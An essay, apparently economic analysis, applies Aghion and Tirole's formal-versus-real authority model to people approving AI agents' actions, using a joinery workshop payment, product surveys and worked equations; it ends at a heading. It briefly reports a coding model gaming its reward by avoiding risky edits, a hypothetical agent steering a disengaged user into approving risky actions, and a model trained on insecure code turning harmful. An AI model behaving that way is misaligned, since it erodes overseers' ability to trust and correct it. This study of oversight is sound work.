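# Formal and Real Authority When People Approve AI Agents' Actions

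## What it means to approve an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or paying bills. A wrong action can cost money or destroy data, so most commercial agents stop at certain points and ask a person for permission. The approver is the person who has the right to allow or refuse the action, usually the user who set the task. AI companies and governments both rely on this safeguard, yet many approvers allow nearly everything, often without reading it. Economists had studied how much control people in this position keep within firms long before anyone asked the same question about software.

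### One payment at a joinery workshop

In an imaginary example, the owner of a small joinery workshop has given an AI agent access to the accounting program, the shared mailbox and the firm's payment account. Once a week she tells it to match each supplier invoice to an order and a delivery note, query any that don't match, and pay the rest. The agent asks her permission before it opens a file, sends an email or makes a payment. She has already allowed about thirty requests, most of them to open a PDF, when the agent asks to pay Harlow Timber $3,800 for invoice 2207, which is for forty oak boards and is due the next day. Below the request are two buttons, Allow and Refuse, and a note that the invoice matches the order.

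The delivery note, which she does not see, records thirty-four boards. The agent assumed that the other six were coming on a later van because an email from the supplier mentions a second delivery. The account number on the payment comes from the same email and differs from the one the firm paid last month. The prompt also doesn't mention that the agent could have paid $3,230 for the boards that arrived and asked Harlow Timber about the rest. Everything she is missing is in files she is allowed to open, and finding it would take her perhaps five minutes for this one invoice.

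The agent may be right on every count, since suppliers do change banks and do split deliveries. She cannot tell from the prompt.

Products much like this are already on sale. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* connects its Claude model to QuickBooks accounting software and PayPal, and includes a ready-made workflow for chasing invoices. Anthropic promises owners that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays." The gap between an action and the reasoning behind it also appears in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its programming agent, describes a user who said "cancel my job." The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt showing that command would have looked fine to anyone who did not remember the job's exact name.

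An agent's capability does not determine how often it asks for approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. They can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let an agent that can only call a calculator run all day unsupervised. Somebody chose where the workshop owner's prompts would appear and what they would display.

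### The points at which a person can decide

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action just before it runs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026 and found such prompts in 15. Someone approving a payment, for example, sees the exact sum and account while she can still stop it. But according to Wang and colleagues, one request to a programming agent to rework a login module can set off dozens of prompts, because each file change and each command needs its own answer. Some developers try to make the prompts easier to answer. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the Chinese company Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains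 complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. This helps a user who cannot read the command, though she then depends on the explanation being right.

Plan approval comes earlier, when the agent outlines the whole task and the person accepts or rejects the outline before work begins. Some designs also let the person change the plan. Feng and colleagues describe agents whose users edit it directly, and others that redraft it when the user asks for changes. IMDA suggests that editing may be more productive than simply accepting or rejecting a plan when the case is complex. But the workshop owner could fully agree with "match the invoices, query discrepancies, pay the rest" and still pay $570 for boards she never received, because the question of whether six late boards count as a discrepancy comes up only once the work is under way.

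With a standing rule, the person decides a whole class of cases in advance, and the agent no longer asks about them. The owner might let it pay any existing supplier up to $500. She might also forbid payment to any account number the firm has not used before, which would have stopped invoice 2207 more reliably than a prompt at the end of a long morning. Wang and colleagues found limits on what the agent may access in 16 of the 21 systems they studied, and written policies in 14.

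Permissive rules can allow far more than the people who set them intended. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed Codex, the company's programming agent, to run any command beginning with "python." Because Python is a general-purpose programming language, this allows almost anything.

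A person can also interrupt the work. In some of the designs that Feng and colleagues describe, she can pause the agent or take over from it; in the most autonomous one, she has only an emergency off-switch. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that users should always be able to shut an agent down gracefully. They acknowledged that stopping partway through a task can cause problems, for example when an agent has sent only two of the invitations to a five-person meeting. Interruption also depends on somebody watching at the right moment, which the workshop owner bought an agent to avoid.

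It is less work for the owner to read a record of the agent's actions afterwards than to approve each one. Shavit and colleagues favored such a ledger because it can cover many more actions than approval can without slowing the work, but they added that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse. Dayos, a software company whose practice IMDA describes, takes this approach in its internal IT support. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Later review is poorly suited to payments and emails. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes an email to an outsider, along with a financial trade and a deleted database, as an effect that nobody can undo. If the Harlow Timber account number is fraudulent, the owner will see in the log where her money went only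 after the agent has sent it.

Finally, the person can hand approval to an automated reviewer, a separate AI system that allows or blocks the agent's actions in her place. In OpenAI's version, Codex works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and the reviewer decides whether to allow requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases, and the user heard about the other three. Overall, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than it did with manual approval.

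Using models to review agents' actions is quickly becoming more common. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 systems they surveyed used a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and concluded that production teams had found human participation more reliable. But OpenAI released a reviewer for Codex, one of the systems they named, in the month their survey closed. Their finding is therefore better read as a snapshot than as the industry's judgment. Anthropic built a similar reviewer for Claude Code but still warns against substituting it for careful human review when the stakes are high.

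Real products combine these arrangements. An owner who approves the plan, sets a spending limit and leaves the rest to an automated reviewer has made three decisions about her payments but may never have seen invoice 2207.

### Approval as a safeguard, 2023 to 2026

When Shavit and colleagues wrote, the leading model was GPT-4, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They argued for human approval because testing could establish so little about an agent. An agent may need to take many correct steps in a row, so rare errors add up, and no test covers everything it will meet in use. Until evaluation improved, they thought, companies and users might have to rely on human approval for high-stakes actions. Approval was meant to limit "egregious failures," such as a large, irreversible payment that nobody had authorized. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for the ingredients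 of a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. If the agent had needed explicit approval, the user would have seen the purchase before it was made.

They did not assume that the user would look at each action before approving it. They noted that a person who has many decisions to approve must approve each one quickly and so considers it less. They asked, but did not answer, what practices, such as minimum review times, would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp," and how to evaluate whether human oversight was meaningful.

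Feng and colleagues define five roles for the user, in order of rising autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot go on alone, because it lacks a password, has hit a failure, or needs her to sign off on something consequential. A consultant might describe what she wants from a report, while an approver only confirms or rejects a format the agent has already picked. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for tasks full of low-stakes decisions. A payment run does not fit that description. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, has since adopted all five levels of their scale.

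Feng and colleagues are blunter about routine approval than Shavit and colleagues. They ask how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping," and suggest that an agent with aims contrary to the user's could gradually lead a disengaged user to approve risky actions. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own and another can do so only after a user's simple approval. A safety test that scores only what each agent can do alone would rate the second as safer, but Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar. If they are right, whether an approval step reduces the risk depends on what the person does with it.

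Singapore's framework turns the idea into advice for companies. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, and recommends requiring approval at chosen checkpoints instead: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and outgoing messages, unusual behavior, and limits that users set for themselves. The aim is to keep people "meaningfully accountable" for what agents do, so approval is meant to do more than catch errors. To stop approvals from becoming automatic, IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk plain, training in how agents tend to fail, and, for high-risk actions, a written justification before the person answers. The May 2026 version added advice that companies measure how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to respond. A low rate of rejections and changes may signal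 rubber-stamping, but an excellent agent would also produce one, so companies need other evidence to interpret it. In October 2026 a minister told parliament that the government was reviewing and strengthening its rules for increasingly autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Who is deciding?

All of these proposals treat unread approval as a lapse to repair with better prompts, slower clicks or audits, and sometimes it is one. Trębacz and colleagues report that users approve commands they do not fully understand, out of fatigue, lack of expertise or both, and Claude Code's users accept 93% of its prompts. But an owner who has allowed thirty requests that morning and regretted none of them is not obviously careless when she allows the next. Spending five minutes checking every invoice would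 take most of the time the agent saves her, and refusing at random would leave good suppliers unpaid.

The workshop owner can always refuse the agent's requests but almost never does, so it is unclear who is deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. They start from Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority as a boss's accepted right to select what a worker does, and from Max Weber's observation that officials who own none of a bureaucracy's machinery may still have substantial control over it. The owner has formal authority over every payment her firm makes, but the agent chose the sum, date and account number for invoice 2207, and she pressed Allow without knowing any of its reasons.

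## Formal and real authority: the economic model

Aghion and Tirole had human employees in mind, so suppose the workshop owner hires a buyer to find her a new timber supplier. She makes the final decision on which yard they use, but he does the search, and he would rather use a yard near his home than the one that sells the best oak for the money. In the model, she is the principal and he is the subordinate. The model shows how often the workshop ends up using his preferred yard, even though she can always overrule him.

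### The set-up

There are at least three yards, and at first neither the owner nor the buyer can tell them apart. One yard would be best for the owner, earning her a profit of B. One would be best for the buyer, giving him a private benefit of b, which includes anything he values about the choice besides his wage, such as less work or a chance to look good. They can also do nothing, which gives each of them zero. For each of them, at least one yard is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. Such a yard might take a deposit and then go bankrupt.

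Congruence, written α, measures how well the buyer's favorite yard serves the owner. If they use his favorite, she can expect a profit of αB. In the simplest version, only two yards are worth considering. One earns her B and the other earns her nothing, and α is the chance that his favorite is also hers. Similarly, β measures how well her favorite serves him. If they use her favorite, he can expect βb. In the simplest version, α and β are equal.

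First, a contract gives one of them formal authority, for now the owner. Next, each investigates privately. The buyer's initiative, e, is the chance that his search succeeds. If it does, he learns what every yard is worth to both of them, and if not, he learns nothing. The owner's review effort, E, works the same way. Raising either chance takes effort, and each further step takes more than the last. The buyer then recommends a yard if he has learned anything, and the owner picks a yard or none.

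Writing g for the cost of effort (each party has a different cost function), the owner's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term covers the case where her own inquiries succeed. She then picks her favorite and earns B, whatever the buyer recommends. The second term covers the case where her inquiries fail, with chance 1 − E, and his succeed, with chance e. She then accepts his recommendation, which is worth αB to her on average. If both fail, nothing happens and she earns zero. The last term is the cost of her inquiries.

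### Why an uninformed principal approves

The second term assumes that the owner accepts a recommendation she knows nothing about. Suppose her own inquiries have failed and the buyer recommends a yard. Choosing a different yard at random would lose money on average, and doing nothing would earn her zero. Accepting earns αB on average, which is positive whenever α is positive. So she accepts, and she would do the same if she were perfectly diligent and unbiased. The buyer has real authority in these cases, even though she could overrule him.

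This holds even when congruence is low. In the simplest version with α = 0.1, the owner knows that nine out of ten recommendations are wrong for her, but she still does better accepting them all than refusing them all.

This depends heavily on how much harm a wrong recommendation can do. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favorite never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. If a wrong yard instead left the owner worse off by L, blind approval would benefit her on average only when αB is greater than (1 − α)L. With α = 0.6, she should start refusing once the possible loss exceeds one and a half times the possible gain.

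Aghion and Tirole consider a related case, in which one of the serious options would lose the principal money. Her formal authority then regains some of its force if the subordinate can prove what he has found, because she can withhold approval until he shows her that his proposal is not the loss-making one. They call information "hard" if the other party can check it instantly and at no cost. If he has only "soft" information, meaning his word, she cannot use her veto this way.

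### Less control, more initiative

How much effort each party makes depends on what they expect of the other. If the owner raises E slightly, she becomes a little more likely to earn B, but in those extra cases she gives up the eαB that she would have earned on average by relying on the buyer. Her net gain is (1 − αe)B, and she keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in:

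(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more small step. The buyer's payoff is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e). His own effort affects only the last two terms, since his search is wasted whenever the owner has already found her favorite. His condition is therefore

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

So the owner reviews more when the stakes are higher, when she trusts the buyer less and when she expects him to find less. The buyer searches less when she is more likely to overrule him. A principal who reviews less therefore loses control over the choice, but her subordinate is more likely to have something worth proposing.

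As an example, let B = b = 1 and α = 0.6. Let the owner's effort cost 3E²/2 and the buyer's e²/2, so their marginal costs are 3E and e. The conditions become 1 − 0.6e = 3E and 1 − E = e. Substituting the second into the first gives 0.4 + 0.6E = 3E, so E = 1/6 and e = 5/6. The owner finds her own favorite and decides in 17% of cases. In 69%, she approves the buyer's proposal without reviewing it. In the remaining 14%, neither finds anything and nothing happens. Four in ten of the unreviewed proposals are not her best choice, so she approves a yard other than her favorite in 28% of all cases.

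If the owner's cost of review doubles, perhaps because she has taken on other work, her condition becomes 1 − 0.6e = 6E. E falls to 2/27, about 7%, and e rises to 25/27, about 93%. The buyer's proposal now passes unreviewed in 86% of cases. The owner approves the wrong yard more often, in 34% of cases, but her overall payoff rises from 0.54 to 0.57. Most of this gain comes from spending less effort on review. Her profit before effort costs also rises slightly, from 0.583 to 0.588, because the buyer has a proposal more often.

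| Case | Principal decides | Proposal passes unreviewed | Nothing happens | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example, α = 0.6 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Cost of review doubled | 7% | 86% | 7% | 0.57 |
| Lower congruence, α = 0.3 | 26% | 55% | 19% | 0.32 |
| Higher congruence, α = 0.9 | 5% | 91% | 5% | 0.86 |

That overload can help the principal is a feature of these numbers. Aghion and Tirole show only that the effect could go either way.

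They also say that the trade-off doesn't apply to every kind of supervision. When everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, more checking makes people behave better. In their model, review discourages initiative because the subordinate's job is to find out which option is good, and a principal who finds out for herself doesn't need his work.

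Even for that sort of job, the effect can reverse. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) starts from Apple's designers, who often described Steve Jobs's interventions as motivating. He once asked for fifty versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. In the model, the subordinate looks for an idea, and the principal then investigates what it is worth to each of them. She may block an idea he wanted to go ahead, but she may also block one that would have hurt them both, and that second possibility makes his search more worthwhile. A buyer therefore has reason to welcome a check on the yard's accounts if he would take the blame for a bankrupt supplier, but not if he cares only about his drive to work.

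The result depends on whether the ideas that the principal would reject are, on average, also bad for the subordinate. If they are, more review raises his effort. This is in some tension with the 1997 model, in which high congruence is a reason to review less. In Orzach and Quist's version, review is most likely to motivate the subordinate when the conflict of interest is small and the extra information is valuable.

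### What gives a subordinate more real authority

Aghion and Tirole trace overload mainly to the number of people a principal supervises, her span of control. If she has m identical subordinates, her cost depends on her total effort across all of them, and the condition for each becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). In the worked example, hiring a second buyer for a separate task affects her review of each buyer the same way as doubling her costs. With ten buyers, 97% of cases on each task end in an unreviewed proposal.

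They also argue that a well-run firm will always be somewhat overloaded. It hires an extra subordinate who would reduce profit if everyone's behavior stayed the same, because the principal then has less time, which encourages the others to search harder. She might prefer to have fewer subordinates and promise to leave them alone, but they would not believe her, since she would later have both the time and a reason to check. Overload makes such a promise unnecessary because it leaves her too little time to check on everyone.

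Urgency works through the cost of delay. For this part Aghion and Tirole let the principal start her review only after the subordinate has made a proposal. Suppose the buyer has recommended a yard, the need for timber lasts T days, and the owner can investigate before signing. His yard would earn her αB a day on average, so that is what each day of investigation costs. In return she has some chance of finding her own favorite, which would earn (1 − α)B a day more for as long as the need lasts. If h is her initial rate of success per day and r is the rate at which she discounts later profits, approving without any check is optimal when

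α/(1 − α) ≥ h × (1 − exp(−rT))/r

When discounting is negligible, the right-hand side is h × T. With α = 0.6, the left-hand side is 1.5. If the owner has a 10% chance per day of finding the better yard, she should immediately approve any recommendation whose benefits last fifteen days or less. For a thirty-day need, she should investigate for up to fifteen days. With α = 0.9, the left-hand side rises to 9, and she should approve anything lasting up to ninety days without investigating.

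A subordinate could exploit this by holding back a proposal that mainly serves his own interests until the principal has little time to examine it. Aghion and Tirole mention this tactic but don't model it. They add that it might backfire, because a late proposal could make the principal suspicious.

In the model, trust means a high α. In the table, raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the share of cases that the owner decides herself from 17% to 5%. A principal can influence α through hiring, training, and rules that exclude some options. She can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. This requires her to hold back at times when she knows of a better option, which is different from approving a proposal because she doesn't know enough to judge it.

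In the basic model, money doesn't motivate the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole then allow a bonus that he receives only when the principal earns her full profit. The bonus gives him more reason to search, so he is more likely to have a proposal. It also leaves the principal with less to gain, so she checks less. Both effects increase his real authority. If the bonus is worth more to him than his private benefit, he always recommends her favorite, and his real authority costs her only the bonus. They see this pattern in General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure and reward.

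### Giving away the right to decide

The owner could go further and give the buyer the formal right to choose. If his search succeeds, he takes his favorite and she cannot stop him. If it fails and hers succeeds, she suggests her favorite and he accepts it. Her payoff becomes eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E), and the two conditions change to (1 − e)B = g′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g′(e). She reviews less and he searches more than when she keeps the right.

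In the worked example, with β also at 0.6, she stops reviewing and his search always succeeds. (The simple quadratic cost functions used here allow certain success, though Aghion and Tirole's own do not.) Her payoff is then 0.60, compared with 0.54 when she keeps the right. With the same cost functions but α and β below about 0.36, she would do better to keep it. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013), a survey of the research that followed, describes a cut-off of this kind as central to the theory, with the gain in initiative outweighing the loss of control only above some level of congruence.

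An owner who keeps the right to decide can also end up with less information. Suppose the buyer already knows which yards are worth a visit, and telling her would make her review easier. He expects βb if she learns everything and eb if she learns nothing, because in the second case his own choice goes through whenever his search succeeds. So he tells her only if β is greater than e. In the worked example β is 0.6 and e is 0.83, so he keeps the list to himself. A buyer with the formal right to choose never loses by sharing the list, since what she learns can't hurt him and may help him when his own search fails. But when their interests are very close and passing on information takes some effort, a subordinate buyer may tell her more than an independent one would.

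Despite these advantages, Aghion and Tirole see several reasons to keep the right to decide. A principal who already knows a subject well gains little from anyone else's initiative, which may be why companies hold on to decisions about their core business. Decisions that affect the whole firm, such as advertising or bargaining with unions, usually stay at headquarters, while divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing. The subordinate might also make a choice that is disastrous for the principal. But if she reviews very little, she can stop such a choice only when she happens to know enough to recognize it, or when she can make the subordinate prove that his proposal is safe.

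People may also keep the right to decide because they value control itself. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which subjects gave up expected earnings to stay in control. Inside a firm, the boss can usually take back a right she has delegated. Aghion and colleagues point out that courts generally won't enforce an agreement not to do so, so an employee's independence often depends on the boss's reputation for not interfering.

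### Evidence from organizations

Aghion and colleagues, one of whom helped create the theory, concede that few of its many predictions have been tested rigorously against data, largely because researchers struggle to measure things like decentralization and information within a firm.

The survey's most direct evidence on congruence comes from research that uses trust as a stand-in for it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked plant managers how much they could invest without headquarters' permission and how much say they had over hiring, marketing and new products. Plants had more autonomy in regions where people generally trust one another. Among multinationals, autonomy depended most on how much people in the parent company's country trusted people in the plant's country. American companies, for example, gave their British plants more freedom than comparable French companies did. Daron Acemoglu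 and colleagues studied French and British firms and found more delegation in young firms, in firms close to the technological frontier, and in industries whose firms differ a lot from one another. In all three cases, the people at the top have less experience to draw on, so they depend more on what their managers know.

In *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model*, a comment on the survey, MacLeod (2014) objects that such patterns cannot establish cause. Trust is a characteristic of a firm and its surroundings that nobody assigned, so trusting regions may differ in other ways that lead firms to delegate. Firms may also choose their structure for reasons unrelated to the theory. MacLeod thinks a proper test would fix the structure from outside and then compare the results. That seems right, so studies in which somebody changed the rules are more informative than the correlations.

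One such change happens routinely at the US Patent Office, which gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades. An examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting an application must grant it, so the uninformed answer is yes. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The time allowed falls by about half between the lowest and highest grades they compared. After accounting for experience, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. The extra patents appear to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese offices were less likely to grant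 patents for the same inventions.

These results are good evidence that reviewers approve more when they are short of time. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, and some promotions raise pay without cutting time, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of seniority. But Frakes and Wasserman did not design their study to test Aghion and Tirole's model. The law requires examiners to approve when they know too little to reject an application, whereas the principal in the model approves because she expects to benefit. The study also doesn't show whether applicants put more work into their inventions when they expected less scrutiny, so it provides evidence about the loss of control but not about initiative.

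A study of a bank's reorganization comes closer to testing initiative. Liberti (2004), in *Initiative, incentives and soft information*, studied the corporate division of a foreign bank in Argentina, which changed its hierarchy between 1999 and 2001. Liberti combined records of credit approvals with surveys in which borrowing firms rated their account managers' effort. In the later published version, *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information*, Liberti reports that loan officers with more authority put more effort into producing and using soft information, which a superior cannot easily verify. They also relied on it more, relative to hard information, than officers with only partial authority or none. Aghion and Tirole predicted this response. However, the evidence comes from one bank, and more effort doesn't by itself mean that the bank made better loans.

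A randomized experiment suggests another way that less oversight can improve work. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, removed checklists that employees in a company's stores had to complete. The benefits appeared only in stores where regional managers had predicted that the change would help. They came with greater trust and commitment, and did not seem to result from the time employees saved. The 1997 model leaves out how a subordinate feels about his boss, and he works harder under light review because his choice is more likely to stand. After the trial, the whole company dropped a checklist that employees found demeaning but kept another that helped them coordinate production.

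## Where the model fits AI agents and where it does not

If the workshop owner gives the search for a timber yard to an AI agent instead of the buyer, the model still fits in two ways: she has the final say, and she knows less than whoever made the proposal. But the model's results also depend on four assumptions: the buyer has aims of his own, he searches harder when she checks less, his favorite yard never leaves her worse off than no yard at all, and no one else is involved in the decision. Each assumption needs some adjustment before it describes an AI agent.

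### Aims, dispositions and mistakes

The buyer favors the yard near his home because he wants a short drive, but no such preference explains invoice 2207. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the law and economics of human agents to AI, and finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. People who act for others usually do harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do it through incompetence, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar case and misstates the company's policy. If an AI agent has no interests of its own, α doesn't seem to measure anything.

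For the decision to approve, it hardly matters whether an agent's bad proposals come from mistakes or from different preferences, so the model can treat both the same way. An owner who knows nothing about a proposal cares how well such proposals serve her on average. If four in ten are worth nothing to her, α is 0.6 whether the agent prefers another yard or has misread a price list.

The rest of the model does not fit an AI agent's honest mistakes. When the buyer's search fails, he knows it and recommends nothing, but an agent may misread an email and propose a payment anyway. The buyer knows what every yard offers when he chooses his favorite, while a mistaken agent could pick the one that is about to go bankrupt. A bonus can persuade the buyer to recommend the owner's favorite, but it can't correct a misreading. Pay and penalties work through self-interest, as Kolt points out, and AI agents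 don't value money or freedom by default. A developer could train an agent to care about its own money, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to solve. Honest mistakes do leave the owner better off in one respect. The buyer kept his list of promising yards to himself to protect his choice, but an agent that has misread a delivery note has no reason to hide the note.

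Mistakes also differ in how consistent they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a model each question at least thirty times and split its errors into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and variance, the scatter among its answers. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among repeated attempts at the same programming task, although longer attempts scored about as well as shorter ones. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

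A preference shows up as a consistent bias. The buyer would recommend the nearby yard thirty times out of thirty, and an owner who noticed could write a rule against it. Random errors have no such pattern, so her records may show how often the agent is wrong but not which payment is wrong today. She could, however, have the agent do the job twice and check only the invoices on which the two runs disagree. That would catch many random errors but not the buyer's preference, which would produce the same recommendation both times.

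Training does give models some consistent leanings. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave language models twenty business dilemmas, such as whether to halt production when contamination is rising but still within the legal limit. Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, a version of Meta's Llama favored the more cautious or principled option in ten of the twenty. After that training it favored that option in nineteen, and small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in all twenty. Park then added a line of pressure toward the other option, for instance that bankruptcy was likely within months. Where a model had started on the cautious side, the added line changed its majority answer in 67% of cases for the raw Llama, 9% for the trained Llama, 25% for OpenAI's model and 2% for Anthropic's.

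Whether such a leaning lowers α depends on the user. An owner who would have halted production anyway loses nothing by it. Park's conclusion that better prompting can't remove the constraint goes further than the experiments. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so the results don't show what a page of careful instructions would achieve. The experiments do show that an agent can have something like a preference that its user neither chose nor knew about.

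Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn economists against simply relabeling their models of people as models of AI agents. They cite experiments in which language models chose much as a textbook economic agent would, but they also cite researchers who question whether those preferences are stable. In one case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began suggesting a hired assassin to a user with marital trouble. So the owner may learn little from an agent's good record on invoices about how it will choose a timber yard.

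### Effort that doesn't depend on review

The buyer searches less when the owner reviews more, a response that Aghion and Tirole call a crucial feature of any model of initiative. An AI agent has no obvious reason to do the same. Most people dislike work, as Hadfield and Koh observe, but developers can at least try to design an AI agent's rewards to rule out shirking. An owner who refuses ten proposals in a row may change what the agent proposes next, but probably not how hard it searches.

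In the worked example, doubling the owner's cost of review raised her payoff from 0.542 to 0.572. Suppose that an AI agent takes his place and its chance of success stays at 5/6 whatever she does. Her condition becomes 1 − 0.6 × 5/6 = 6E, so E falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Her payoff is then

1/12 + (11/12 × 5/6 × 0.6) − 3 × (1/12)² = 0.521

She saves about 0.02 in review effort and loses about 0.04 in profit.

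| Case | Principal decides | Proposal passes unreviewed | Profit before effort costs | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost of review | 17% | 69% | 0.583 | 0.542 |
| Cost doubled, human subordinate | 7% | 86% | 0.588 | 0.572 |
| Cost doubled, AI agent with e fixed at 5/6 | 8% | 76% | 0.542 | 0.521 |

If the agent's effort e is fixed, overload can't help the principal. The agent doesn't react to how much she reviews, so making review harder never improves the best result she can get.

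The case for giving away the right to decide also fails. Giving it away raised the owner's payoff to 0.60 when the buyer responded by searching harder. If e stays at 5/6, giving it away lowers her payoff to about 0.505, because she loses the chance to overrule the agent and gets no extra effort in return.

A capable agent can still leave the owner better off. If its search always succeeded, her payoff would be 0.627 at the original cost of review, more than she got with the buyer. Doubling that cost would still reduce her payoff, to 0.613. She gains because the agent is good at searching, and she would gain more if review cost less.

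The best reply is that initiative can respond through training. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it faced no penalty for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

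That looks much like a subordinate who stops making suggestions because his boss keeps criticizing them. The buyer's mechanism is slightly different, because he
searches less when his work is likely to be wasted, not when he fears blame. More importantly, the agent's behavior is shaped by all its users together. Each round of Composer's training draws on billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes), so an owner who approves everything doesn't make her own agent show more initiative. If most users were lenient, the agent might become bolder for everyone, including those who kept checking. An owner therefore has no reason to review less to encourage her agent's initiative.

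The developer can also change the reward at any time, as Cursor did. It may respond to refusals by investing less in a feature that users keep blocking, or by treating the refusals as a list of faults to fix. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt by the model to exploit its reward "essentially becomes a bug report." If refusals work like that, more review would produce better proposals, the opposite of what happens with the buyer. In either case, an approval given without reading is a poor guide for training because the person has not judged the proposal.

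### Proposals that are worse than nothing

In the model, an uninformed principal accepts any proposal because the worst outcome is that she gains nothing. That is roughly true when an agent asks to open a PDF, but false when it asks to delete files or send money to a new account. People approve both kinds of request with the same Allow button.

The test for a yard that loses money applies here too. If a share q of proposals is harmful and costs the approver L each time, while each of the others earns her G, blind approval beats blind refusal only when

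L/G < (1 − q)/q

If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, blind approval is better as long as her average loss from a harmful action is less than 999 times her gain from a harmless one. If one in a hundred is harmful, the limit is 99 times.

Applied to payments, those multiples allow only modest losses. Suppose a correct payment by the agent is worth $4 to the workshop owner because it saves her a few minutes' work. With one harmful payment in a thousand, she should approve blindly only if the average harmful one costs her less than $3,996. If a fraudster took the whole $3,800 for invoice 2207, the loss would be just under that limit, but losing $10,000 on a larger invoice would exceed it. At one harmful payment in a hundred, the limit drops to $396. The calculation also treats her as risk-neutral, as Aghion and Tirole treat their principal. A small firm that a single large loss could close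 should set its limit much lower.

She doesn't know q, either. She has allowed about thirty requests this morning without trouble, but even if nearly one in ten requests were harmful, she would see thirty harmless ones in a row about one time in twenty. Most of those requests were to open files, so she can infer even less from them about payments. And if the agent makes the same mistake on every invoice from a supplier, the losses will occur together. Hadfield and Koh have a wider worry that many firms may run copies of one agent, so that its errors don't cancel out across the economy.

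Requiring the subordinate to prove that his proposal won't lose money, as in Aghion and Tirole's footnote on loss-making options, works only with hard information. The note on the workshop owner's screen that the invoice matches the order is soft information, because she would have to open the files to confirm it. If the accounting program itself displayed last month's account number beside today's, that would be close to hard information. The owner could then refuse until the numbers matched or somebody explained the change, even if she knew nothing about suppliers or split deliveries.

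Many actions don't come with such proof. A user who can't read code gets no hard information from three hundred lines of it, however honestly the agent presents them. Aghion and Tirole suggest using the original contract to rule out harmful options that both sides can recognize beforehand, as the owner's standing rule against unfamiliar account numbers does. When the harm becomes clear only later, they would give the principal a veto for that case alone, but she would again have to recognize the case when it arrives.

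### The developer behind the agent

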